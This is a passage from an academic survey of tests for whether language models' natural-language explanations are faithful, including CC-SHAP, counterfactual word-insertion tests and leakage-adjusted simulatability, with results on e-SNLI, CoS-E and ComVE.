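a(xᵢ) = Σ_{k in label} a(xᵢ, l_k) + Σ_{k in explanation} a(xᵢ, l_k)

Every input token thus gets two scores, which form two attribution vectors, one for the label and one for the explanation. For the hamburger question, the label's vector has high scores on the chosen answer, "have fun", in the list of choices. The explanation's vector is more even, with peaks on words such as "trying".

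The researchers did not compare the vectors directly. They checked what happens when the high-scoring tokens are missing, using remove-and-retrain, a procedure that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced to test attribution methods. It works as follows:

1. In every training and test example, mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
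2. Train a new joint model on the masked training examples and test it on the masked test examples.
3. Do the same with 10% of tokens chosen at random, as a baseline.
4. Repeat with 20% and 30%.

If a model trained without high-scoring tokens does worse than one trained without random tokens, the scores have identified useful words. Wiegreffe and colleagues first confirmed this for labels and explanations separately. Masking tokens with high label scores reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking tokens with high explanation scores harmed the explanations more than random masking did.

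Masking the tokens that mattered most to the explanation reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens that mattered most to the label. Masking the label's most important tokens also degraded the explanations more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

The effect on explanations is harder to assess than the effect on labels, because the quality score first falls and then recovers as explanations get worse. More damage therefore means a score below the random baseline before the minimum, but above it afterwards. With only three levels of masking, this leaves much room for interpretation. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) add in *FRAME* that such scores mix the explanation's contribution with what the predicting model already learned in pretraining.

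Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise both tests for loosely defined thresholds and for design choices with little justification. The first criticism is right, because agreement in one direction would have been enough to pass, and the result only had to be "notably different" from that of random masking. The second is partly unfair, because Wiegreffe and colleagues compared several ways of computing the scores.

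In that comparison, plain gradients did about as well as gradients multiplied by the input, yet the two variants mostly selected different tokens. They shared 17% of their selections when each chose the top 10% of tokens, 24% at 20%, and 31% at 30%. Two random selections would share about 10%, 20% and 30%. Two nearly unrelated sets of words can evidently do about equally well on this test, so passing it does not identify the words that the original model relied on.

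### What passing the tests implies

Every part of a model depends on the input embeddings, so if noise makes the input unreadable, the label and the explanation will both fail, even if separate parts of the network produce them. A useful control would be to add the same noise to two separately trained T5 models, one that only predicts labels and one that only writes explanations. If both also broke down at noise levels between 15 and 20, the joint model's behaviour would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not report such a control.

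There is some evidence that Gaussian noise does more than remove the relevant information. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model on ComVE, a task of spotting statements that go against common sense. The model switched to the other answer when they replaced the decisive words, but gave the two answers similar probabilities when they added noise. They concluded that the noise also damaged the model's grasp of the task.

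Moderate noise would be more informative because it changes only some labels, so researchers could check whether the explanations change on the same examples. The published curves don't show this because they average over whole datasets. In one example, the label and explanation do change together. The question is where a man who wants air conditioning while watching the game will install it. The model outputs "house" up to σ² = 15. At σ² = 20, it outputs "movie theatre" with the explanation that "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie".

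The reconstruction account also predicts this apparently close link. The model's own label is part of its input when it generates the explanation, so a new label leads to a new justification. To rule this out, a researcher could force the model to start with its original label while adding noise to the rest of the input. If the explanation still deteriorated at the noise level that would have changed the label, the label token could not be the cause.

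Remove-and-retrain has a different weakness, since it never tests the original model on the masked text. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the procedure measures a series of newly trained models, so it gives more information about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. In the swing example, labeling the pair and explaining the label both require the words "child", "woman", "daughter" and "mother", so masking them would hurt performance on both tasks even if two unrelated models did them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias in the procedure's scores for attribution methods and recommends using the procedure more cautiously.

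The T5 results therefore rule out fairly little. They are evidence against explanations that ignore the words that matter for the label. But a model that reconstructs its explanations would pass both tests, and a model that computes the label and the explanation largely separately might also pass, provided that both computations need the same parts of the text. Failing the tests would not have been conclusive either. An explanation of a dozen words can go wrong in more places than a label of one or two, so it could break down at lower noise levels even if the same hidden states produced both.

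### CC-SHAP: comparing contributions in an unchanged model

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They designed it to work without noise or retraining on any model with accessible output probabilities. They applied it to prompted decoder-only models, including models that explain after answering.

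It is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the team members are input tokens and the winnings are the probability of an output token. Suppose the model receives the input one word at a time, in random order, with the remaining words masked. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output's probability at the moment that word appears, over all possible orders:

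φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

N is the number of input tokens, S runs over all sets of tokens that do not include j, and val(S) is the output's probability when the input contains only the tokens in S. The tokens' values add up to the output's probability with the full input minus its probability with no input. An exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the tokens, more than a million for 20 tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sampled 2p + 1 subsets for p tokens, or 41 for 20 tokens.

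Three more steps turn these values into a score. The first makes contributions comparable across output tokens by dividing each value by the sum of the absolute values:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The measure then averages these ratios over the answer's tokens and, separately, over the explanation's tokens. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

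Suppose that only three words of the hamburger question matter, and that their Shapley values for the answer "have fun" are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. These numbers are invented. The table compares the resulting ratios with those for two possible explanations:

| Word | Answer | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| friends | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| hamburger | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| eating | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
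| **CC-SHAP with the answer** | | **0.98** | **0.38** |

Explanation A depends on the three words in nearly the same proportions as the answer and scores almost 1. Explanation B depends mainly on "eating", which hardly affected the answer. It still scores 0.38 because all the contributions are positive.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples for each. These are the e-SNLI results for explanations written after the answer:

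| Model | CC-SHAP, base version | CC-SHAP, chat version | Label accuracy, base / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | 23% / 21% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | 23% / 44% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | 33% / 54% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 25% / 25% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 41% / 35% |

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 0.05. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which were trained further to follow instructions, scored higher than their base versions on all five tasks. Falcon showed no clear pattern, and there was no clear relationship between score and model size.

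All these scores are low. Across the five tasks, the averages for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, so even the highest was below Explanation B's score. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that similar contributions are necessary for a faithful explanation, and by that standard these models mostly fail.

However, random guessing would get a third of the e-SNLI labels right, and most of these models did little better than that or worse. If a model's answer barely depends on the content of the two sentences, its explanation may have no sensible pattern of contributions to match. The results also don't contradict those for T5, because the T5 test required only that the words important to one output matter more to the other output than random words do, and even weak agreement could satisfy that.

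### Unnatural inputs and unstable scores

A Shapley value depends on how a model responds when much of its input is missing. A question with half its words masked may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may then reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the importance of the missing words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that texts with masked or erased words were often out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) for an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Fine-tuned models were less sensitive to these changes.

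*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that masked inputs are far less out-of-distribution for models that have trained on similar inputs. Remove-and-retrain has this advantage because it trains each new model on masked text. Researchers therefore face a trade-off between testing a changed model on inputs like those it trained on and testing the original model on inputs that may be unlike its training data.

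Yeo and colleagues tested how well attribution methods identify the words that change a model's judgement. They used pairs of ComVE statements that differ in a few words, one sensible and one not, and kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. Since the differing words must have changed the model's judgement, they expected those words to receive higher scores than the rest. Shapley values gave them higher scores in only 12% of the sensible statements. Activation patching, which copies hidden states between runs of the model, did so nearly 95% of the time across both kinds of statement.

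The comparison favours activation patching, which is bound to highlight the changed words because it works here by swapping exactly those words. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that changed words need not always receive the highest scores. Even so, 12% is a poor result for a method meant to find what influenced the answer. In their experiments on CoS-E, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model scored 89 out of 100 on CC-SHAP and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 15. On a measure based on patching, they scored 39 and 37.

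*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that matters to a prediction and non-zero for one that doesn't. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using them outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. These general results about possible functions don't show how often such errors occur in language models.

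CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so the original study used few examples. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced Shapley values with two faster methods. LIME masks random parts of the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. Layer integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers, and collected 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers.

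Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer and found that cosine similarity hardly distinguished between them. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA with LIME, the average score was 0.077 for the worst of the five and 0.087 for the best. This may be related to the stability of CC-SHAP, whose results are nearly the same in repeated runs even though the model writes different explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank counted this stability as a strength, but a measure of explanations ought to change if their content does.

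Admoni and colleagues recommend Spearman correlation, which compares only how the answer and the explanation rank the input tokens. In the invented example, Explanation B reverses the answer's ranking and would score −1 instead of 0.38. On the ECQA questions, Spearman correlation ranged from 0.05 for the worst explanation to 0.32 for the best. Noisy scores would also produce a wider range, so a wider range is useful only if it reflects real differences.

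Comparing the two attribution methods suggests that noise, or at least dependence on the method, is a serious problem. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. They agreed on the best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues describe the result as moderate agreement.

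The same researchers used the scores to train each model to prefer, in pairs of its own explanations, the one whose contributions better matched the answer's. On ECQA with LIME, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.182 to 0.206, with little change in accuracy. The improvement carried over to other datasets but largely disappeared when they measured it with a different attribution method.

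They argue that the models had not simply learned to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved, even though training did not target it. This is weak evidence, because both measures use the same attribution scores. It is safer to say that the models' labels and explanations came to agree more as measured by LIME. Agreement was unrelated to whether answers were correct, as it should be for a measure of faithfulness.

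### Self-consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank also argue more broadly that existing tests of faithfulness, including their own, measure self-consistency instead. A typical test changes the input or the written reasoning and checks whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other. The outputs can be consistent even if the explanation does not describe the computation that led to the answer.

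To support the argument, they ran eight existing tests on the same models and data, and the results varied widely. For the base version of LLaMA 2 7B on e-SNLI, the proportion of explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on several tests because it never reacted to the changes. The tests therefore can't all be good measures of one property, but some may still measure faithfulness, particularly since some apply to explanations written after the answer and others to reasoning written before it.

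The stronger part of the argument is that a model could use separate parameters for answering and explaining and still be consistent, or use the same parameters and contradict itself. Even if a model passes a test, the next change to the input might expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP as a step closer to the model's internal workings. The step is small, because CC-SHAP computes Shapley values by masking parts of the input and observing the output probabilities, without examining the hidden states.

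Later work has adopted their terminology. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed to use less memory, lists CC-SHAP among its faithfulness metrics but describes it as an assessment of self-consistency.

These tests are hard to check because nobody knows the true reason for a model's answer. To get around this, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different, known reasons, mainly by putting false facts in the prompt. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version is given the false fact that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first version. A good metric should score the matching explanation higher than the mismatched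 one, which random scoring would do half the time.

For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP chose correctly 47% to 56% of the time on three of the four tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On the fourth task, which involved analogies, it scored 35% with one model and 90% with the other, but a separate check suggested that the models had often not adopted the false facts. CC-SHAP could barely tell the real reason from the false one, though it still outperformed the two other metrics for such explanations. The setting is artificial, since the researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves and the two in each pair may differ by a single word, but people who read explanations also need to know whether the stated reason is the real one.

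*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) classes the gradient test and CC-SHAP as measures of "attribution agreement". It points out that even with perfect attribution scores, such measures would check only whether the same parts of the input or the model mattered to both outputs, not what those parts represented. In the swing example, a model might label the pair "entailment" because its hidden states represent the woman as the child's mother, but explain that the woman is playing with a child, which would be true of any adult in the scene. Both outputs could depend on "woman", "mother" and "child" in the same proportions, even though the explanation leaves out the assumption that produced the label.

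## Edited inputs: does the explanation mention what changed the label?

Researchers can test an explanation by inserting a word into the input that changes the label, rather than by comparing which words matter to the label and to its explanation. The inserted word must have contributed to the new label, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They ran it on fine-tuned T5-Base models, and later researchers extended it to prompted models.

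### Inserting a word

In an example from e-SNLI, the test works as follows:

1. The model labels and explains the original example. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" and explains, "Not all men are tall."
2. A program inserts a word, which turns the hypothesis into "A tall person in a blue suit."
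3. The model labels and explains the edited example. The label becomes "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. If the label had stayed the same, the edit would not have counted.
4. The program looks for the inserted word in the new explanation, which is "A man is not a tall person." It does not contain "blue", so it counts as unfaithful.

The inserted words came from two sources. One was a second T5-Base, which the researchers trained to fill gaps of one to three tokens so that the text fitted a given label. During the test, they gave it a label other than the one the tested model had predicted, and it generated words that might lead to that label. The other source was the lexical database WordNet, from which they drew random adjectives to insert before nouns and random adverbs to insert before verbs. They tried four insertions from each source at each of four positions.

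Atanasova and colleagues compared the four designs that Hase and colleagues had used. Two use a single T5 to predict the label and explain it, and two use separate T5s. The table shows the percentage of all test examples for which at least one insertion changed the label but was missing from the new explanation.

| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, explains its predicted label | 31.05 | 48.62 | 42.90 |
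| Joint model, explains from the input alone | 34.63 | 51.06 | 48.20 |
| Separate models, one explanation per possible label | 37.04 | 52.02 | 51.90 |
| Separate models, one explanation from the input alone | 35.63 | 59.04 | 48.70 |

The joint model that explains its predicted label is closest to the usual label-first design. On e-SNLI, insertions changed its label in 63.84% of examples, and the explanation failed the test in 48.63% of those. On CoS-E and ComVE, the explanation failed in 85.58% and 73.84% of the examples where the label changed.

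An example counts toward these figures if any of up to 32 edits exposes a failure, so they don't show that a third or a half of the models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Trying more edits could expose more failures. An explanation can also leave out the inserted word but give another true reason. The insertion might work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to a different part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but suspect that it is rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, since the label changed when the word appeared.

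The program only looks for the inserted word itself, so it would miss a paraphrase, but a manual check of 800 examples found no explanation that paraphrased the inserted text.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test in the same work builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were sufficient for the label, the model should give the new input the same label.

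Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y". A program takes X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis if each has a subject and a verb. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model predicts "neutral" and explains that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicts "entailment". The original label was right because the premise doesn't mention where the people are going next, but the explanation left this out.

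For ComVE, where the model must pick which of two sentences goes against common sense, the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One model had rejected "Monkeys have long necks" because "Monkeys have short necks." When given those two sentences, it rejected "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers found no way to build such inputs for CoS-E.

On e-SNLI, the program could rebuild 39% to 45% of the inputs. The label changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all test examples, which is roughly a fifth of the rebuilt ones. On ComVE, the label changed for 22.7% to 40.3%. A changed label is weaker evidence here than in the insertion test, because even good human explanations often leave out information that the label depends on.

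The two tests give conflicting results for joint models. When insertions from both sources were combined, joint models failed less often than their separate counterparts on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 9 percentage points. In the reconstruction test on ComVE, they failed more often (36.9% and 40.3%, against 22.7% and 28.5%). Atanasova and colleagues concluded that no design was consistently more faithful. The joint and separate designs also differ in more than the number of models, because both separate designs give the explanation to the label predictor. Even in these explanation-first designs, the explanations often omitted the word that had changed the label.

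### Contradictory explanations

Edits can also expose contradictions between two explanations from the same model. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for them in the explanation-first pipeline from the original e-SNLI work. The search has four steps:

1. Train a reverse model that receives a premise and an explanation and outputs a hypothesis.
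2. Turn each of the pipeline's explanations into statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give the reverse model each of these statements with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the pipeline on the new hypothesis and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

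One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the pipeline's explanation was "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it was "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. In a manual check of 100 distinct pairs, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51 per 100 test examples. The true number is probably higher, since the search required an exact match. The researchers also scanned explanations by hand three times and found no contradictions, so casual reading is unlikely to reveal them.

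If two explanations contradict each other, either at least one misdescribes how the model reached its label, or the model made a mistake in reaching it. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same image. If the model detects a dog while processing one question and misses it while processing the other, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both be faithful.

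In the pipeline they tested, bad reasoning is the more likely fault, because the label depends only on the explanation. In a label-first model, the explanation could just as well have been invented to justify a wrong label. One example comes from a joint model tested by Atanasova and colleagues. The premise was about two women having drinks at a bar, and the hypothesis was "Three women are at a bar." The model predicted "contradiction" and explained, "Two women are not three women." After the word "together" was added to the hypothesis, it predicted "entailment" and explained, "Two women are three women." This looks like reconstruction, since the same content reappears in a form that suits the new label, but a model that had confused the two numbers might have written the same sentence.

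### Correlating mentions with effects

A model could score 0% unfaithful on the insertion test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since every inserted word would then appear there. The explanation would not show which words affected the prediction. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and also objects to counting only changed labels. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, so the original test can miss the word with the far larger effect.

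Their correlational counterfactual test uses every insertion, whether or not the label changes. It first measures how far the probabilities of the labels move:

shift = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all labels. The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none. In one example, the premise describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Adding "joyous" before "horses" in the premise produces a shift of 0.7, and the new explanation is "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

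The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). If four insertions produce shifts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that mentions only the first two words scores 0.98, and one that mentions only the first and third scores 0.14. A model that mentions all four gets no credit, because its mentions don't vary with the shifts.

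Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to base versions of Llama 2, with 20 human-explained examples in the prompt. These are the label-first results:

| Model | Unmentioned (%), e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | Correlation, e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.5 | 30.4 | 81.3 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 13B | 39.4 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 70B | 29.3 | 24.1 | 70.0 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

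The explanations on ECQA are the most faithful of the three sets by the original test, but the correlations show that they contain almost no information about which words mattered. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words, important or not. Even the best correlation is only 0.411.

For all three model sizes, writing the explanation before the label gave lower correlations on e-SNLI and higher correlations on ComVE than writing the label first.

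### Verbosity and scale

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, repeated the experiment on 75 base and chat models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt included ten worked examples.

The follow-up suggests that probabilities matter less than the 2024 paper's title implies. A simpler version of the test, which records only whether the label changed, accounted for 92% of the variance in the correlational scores across models and settings, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from comparing words that changed the label with words that didn't. We can't judge an explanation from one unchanged label, but from many we can estimate how often a model mentions words that make no difference. Parcalabescu and Frank, whose CC-SHAP measure also relies on probabilities, had considered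 the use of probabilities an advantage of the 2024 test.

Correlation has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how often insertions change the label. For the simpler version, the relationship is

score = √k · (t − f) / √[(tk + f) · ((1 − t)k + 1 − f)]

where t is the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, f is the share of other inserted words that they mention, and k is the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Take a model that mentions 80% of the words that matter and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the label, it scores 0.6. If about one in a hundred does, the same behaviour scores 0.15.

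Label changes are that rare for strong models. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label of Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open chat model. Most of the errors it could make were therefore mentions of insertions that hadn't changed the label, and it scored better when the prompt asked for concise explanations. The better score is weak evidence that its short explanations are more faithful than its long ones.

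Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called F-AUROC. They ask a chat model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction about length. They plot t against f for each level and compute the area under the outline of the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. Chat training made the length of explanations controllable but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what mattered and leaving out the rest.

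The improvement with scale is encouraging, but as the researchers note, it may not mean that larger models are better at reporting how they reached their labels. If a problem has one natural solution, a model that is good at the task will often name the real cause just by imitating human explanations. Cases where the real cause is something a person would not cite could distinguish accurate reporting from imitation.

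In one example from Qwen 2.5 72B, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors." The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man could be sweeping inside. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

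Insertion tests also miss some causes. If the input already contains one sufficient reason for a label, inserting a second will hardly change the probabilities, even if the model uses both. The program only matches words, so an explanation counts as mentioning the inserted word even if the model wrote that the word was irrelevant.

### G-TEx: giving the model highlighted words

If explanations leave out words that mattered, one remedy is to point those words out to the model. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, did this with G-TEx, a modified self-rationalizing model based on T5-Large or BART-Large. Sun includes it in the 2026 thesis. It works in four steps:

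1. Fine-tune a model to predict labels only.
2. Use that model's attention weights to find the most important parts of each input. These can be single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two parts of the input (such as premise and hypothesis), or pairs of longer phrases. For tokens and token pairs, keep the top 30%.
3. Build a graph in which every token is a node and edges connect the highlighted tokens.
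4. Insert a graph layer three-quarters of the way through the encoder of a second model, and fine-tune that model to write the label and the explanation. In the main version, the layer combines each token's hidden state with the average of its neighbours' states and passes the result on to the next encoder layer.

The table compares an ordinary joint model with the best G-TEx result, which comes from the main version for e-SNLI and ComVE and from any version for ECQA. "All examples" counts failures across the whole test set, and "changed labels" counts only those where an insertion changed the label.

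| Model and dataset | All examples (%) | Changed labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 17.68 → 10.08 | 47.70 → 33.25 |
| BART, e-SNLI | 22.52 → 14.64 | 57.71 → 45.17 |
| T5, ComVE | 68.96 → 57.48 | 92.37 → 90.53 |
| BART, ComVE | 70.50 → 58.32 | 91.09 → 87.91 |
| T5, ECQA | 24.80 → 21.18 | 49.34 → 43.42 |

With BART on ECQA, every method scored 100% unfaithful, so the test could not distinguish between them.

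The largest drops in the "all examples" column are on ComVE, but they come mostly from insertions changing the label less often, not from better explanations. T5's two failure rates imply that insertions changed the label in about 75% of examples for the ordinary model and 63% for G-TEx. When the label did change, G-TEx's explanations were almost as likely as the ordinary model's to omit the inserted word. The choice of highlights also mattered. With pairs of tokens or phrases instead of single tokens, T5's overall failure rate on ComVE rose to about 76%.

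On e-SNLI, the explanations themselves improved, though the ordinary model may have been a weak baseline. The ordinary T5-Large labelled 84.50% of e-SNLI correctly, while the joint T5-Base that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained reached 90.81% with less than a third of the parameters. G-TEx reached about 90%. Part of the benefit came without the graph, since listing the important tokens, taken from phrase pairs, at the end of the input lowered T5's overall rate from 17.68% to 13.19%.

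Sun found that removing the highlighted words affected the label-only T5 more than removing the same number of random tokens did, and that keeping only the highlights preserved its predictions better. But the highlights show what mattered to the label-only model, and a different model writes the explanation. Yuan and colleagues also used the original insertion test, in which a model can raise its score by mentioning more words and never loses points for mentioning the wrong ones. A correlational score would show whether G-TEx selects the words that matter or just repeats more of its input.

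### Unused or unmentioned

Even a well-designed insertion test does not show how the model formed its explanation. The inserted word is still in the input when the model writes the explanation, so the model could mention it while reconstructing a reason from the input and the label. Given "joyous horses", "scrawny" and the label "contradiction", a model could work out the obvious reason without using anything that led to the label.

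An omission is just as ambiguous, as Eftekharizadeh's argument about unmentioned causes implies. The computation behind Qwen's explanation may not have used "greyish", or it may have used the word even though the explanation doesn't mention it. People rarely cite a building's colour as evidence that a man is outdoors, so a model trained on human explanations is unlikely to have learned to mention it.

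## Simulatability: whether explanations help others predict the model

An insertion test checks an explanation against one known cause. A broader approach is to measure whether the explanation helps somebody else predict what the model does, a property that researchers call simulatability. An observer, either a person or another model, predicts the output once from the input alone and once with the explanation added:

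simulatability = acc(input + explanation → model's output) − acc(input → model's output)

Simulatability tests whether an explanation helps others predict the model's actual output, right or wrong, so a good explanation of a wrong answer can score well. The quality score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used in their training comparisons instead measured agreement with the correct label.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

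An explanation can help an observer predict a model's label just by giving the label away, which is called label leakage. For example, one T5 model explained its answer about where a man had found his old water hose by writing that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". Leakage is hard to screen out because discarding every explanation that leaks would also discard most of the good ones. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI give the label away.

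They therefore devised leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a T5-Base model, the simulator, to predict the outputs of the model under study. Randomly remove the input or the explanation during training, so that the simulator learns to use either one alone.
2. For each test example, record whether the simulator is right when it has both, only the input, or only the explanation.
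3. Count an explanation as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone.
4. Average the gain within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, then take the plain average of the two results.

In symbols, with c equal to 1 when the simulator is right and 0 when it is wrong:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ_{non-leaking} [c(input, explanation) − c(input)]

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ_{leaking} [c(input, explanation) − c(input)]

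LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. An invented set of 1,000 examples shows how far the raw and adjusted gains can differ:

| Group | Examples | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 675 | 891 | +24 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 38 | −22 |
| All | 1,000 | 735 | 929 | +19.4 |

Explanations that reveal the answer raise simulation accuracy by 24 points, and those that don't lower it by 22. The raw gain is 19.4 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, which gives (24 − 22)/2, or 1 point.

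Harmful explanations are easy to find in the real data. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the correct answer is "economic boom". The human-written explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong answer choices. The simulator answered correctly when given only the question, but incorrectly when it was also given the explanation.

The adjustment reduces the advantage of leaking but does not remove it. Within the leaking group, the simulator's accuracy with an explanation that reveals the answer is still compared with its accuracy without the explanation, so all 24 points in the example could come from leakage. The non-leaking group is biased too, because it consists of explanations from which the simulator guessed wrong, and these include the ones that point to a different answer. When nearly every explanation leaks, half the score depends on a handful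 of examples.

### Results for T5 models and human explanations

Hase and colleagues scored the four T5 designs that Atanasova and colleagues later used for the insertion test. The table shows the simulator's accuracy when given the explanation, in percent, and the LAS in points with its 95% margin of error.

| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
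| Humans | 98.36 | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Joint model, explains its predicted label | 99.97 | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Joint model, explains from the input alone | 93.72 | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Separate models, one explanation per possible label | 99.84 | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| Separate models, one explanation from the input alone | 93.87 | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |

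On CoS-E, explanations from the joint model that explains its predicted label gave the simulator its highest accuracy, higher than human explanations did. After adjusting for leakage, their score is indistinguishable from zero, so they probably helped mostly by repeating the answer. On SNLI, the same design matched humans, but the margin of error is almost as large as the score because so few of its explanations avoided leaking the label. The scores also vary between training runs. In two more runs on CoS-E, this design scored 0.32 and 6.33.

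Explanations generated for a particular label scored higher than explanations generated from the input alone, in both joint and separate designs. The order of the outputs made no consistent difference. Both separate designs generate the explanation first, and on SNLI one scored higher than the joint model that explains its label, while the other scored lower.

The highest-scoring design writes a justification for every possible answer and then chooses among them. In the insertion test, its explanations omitted label-changing words more often than those of either joint model. Explanations can evidently help an observer predict a label while leaving out something that produced it.

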